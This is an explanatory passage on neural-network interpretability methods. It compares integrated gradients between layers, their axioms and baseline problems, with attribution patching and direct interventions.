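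### Integrated gradients between layers

To map how a whole network computes something, researchers may want to know how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Apollo Research's forum post *Interpretability* argues for measuring this with integrated gradients, partly because they take less computation. With 1,000 features in each layer, testing every pair by removing features takes a million forward passes, while integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50,000 forward and backward passes.

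Their main argument adds a requirement to four of the usual axioms. A hidden layer has no natural set of axes, so we can describe the activation (1, 1) just as well with axes rotated by 45 degrees, where it has a length of 1.41 along the first axis and 0 along the second. They require that the first rotated axis get all the credit. Any path that leaves the straight line between zero and the activation would, for some functions, give some credit to the second axis, so only the straight line is allowed.

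The argument assumes that the four axioms allow only averages of direct paths. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this holds for neural networks only with a further axiom, so the proof needs that axiom too. One commenter rejected completeness and doubted that any sensible method could satisfy it.

The researchers also say they have no principled way to choose the baseline. Using zero for every layer causes a problem with sigmoid units, which output 0.5 when their input is 0. Using each layer's average activation doesn't work either. If a ReLU receives −1 on half the examples and 1 on the other half, its average input is 0, for which it outputs 0, but its average output is 0.5. In both cases, one layer's baseline doesn't produce the next layer's baseline, so the attributions don't add up to the next layer's activations.

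Attribution patching avoids this problem because the corrupted run provides matching values for every layer. But *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that it needs a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. The choice of corrupted prompt also changes what the scores measure. If the replacement name is random, the scores show how the model prefers the right name to a random one, not how it chooses between Mary and John.

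The Apollo researchers combine attributions across many examples by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the result no longer satisfies completeness or shows the direction of the effect.

### What direct intervention adds

An intervention makes a specific change and measures the size and direction of its effect on the model's behavior, without assuming that the gradient stays constant. It can also test several parts together, which would reveal two parts that each look useless when tested alone because the other does the same job.

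The result of an intervention applies only to the replacement value the researcher chose. An activation taken from another prompt may not fit the rest of the clean run, much as shuffling a column can create impossible examples. There are also too many combinations of parts to test them all.

Researchers often use attribution patching to shortlist parts of the model, then patch only those parts. Errors in the attributions can still affect the result, because researchers don't test the parts left off the list. A shortlist of 20 heads would have left out the head that detects repeated names.
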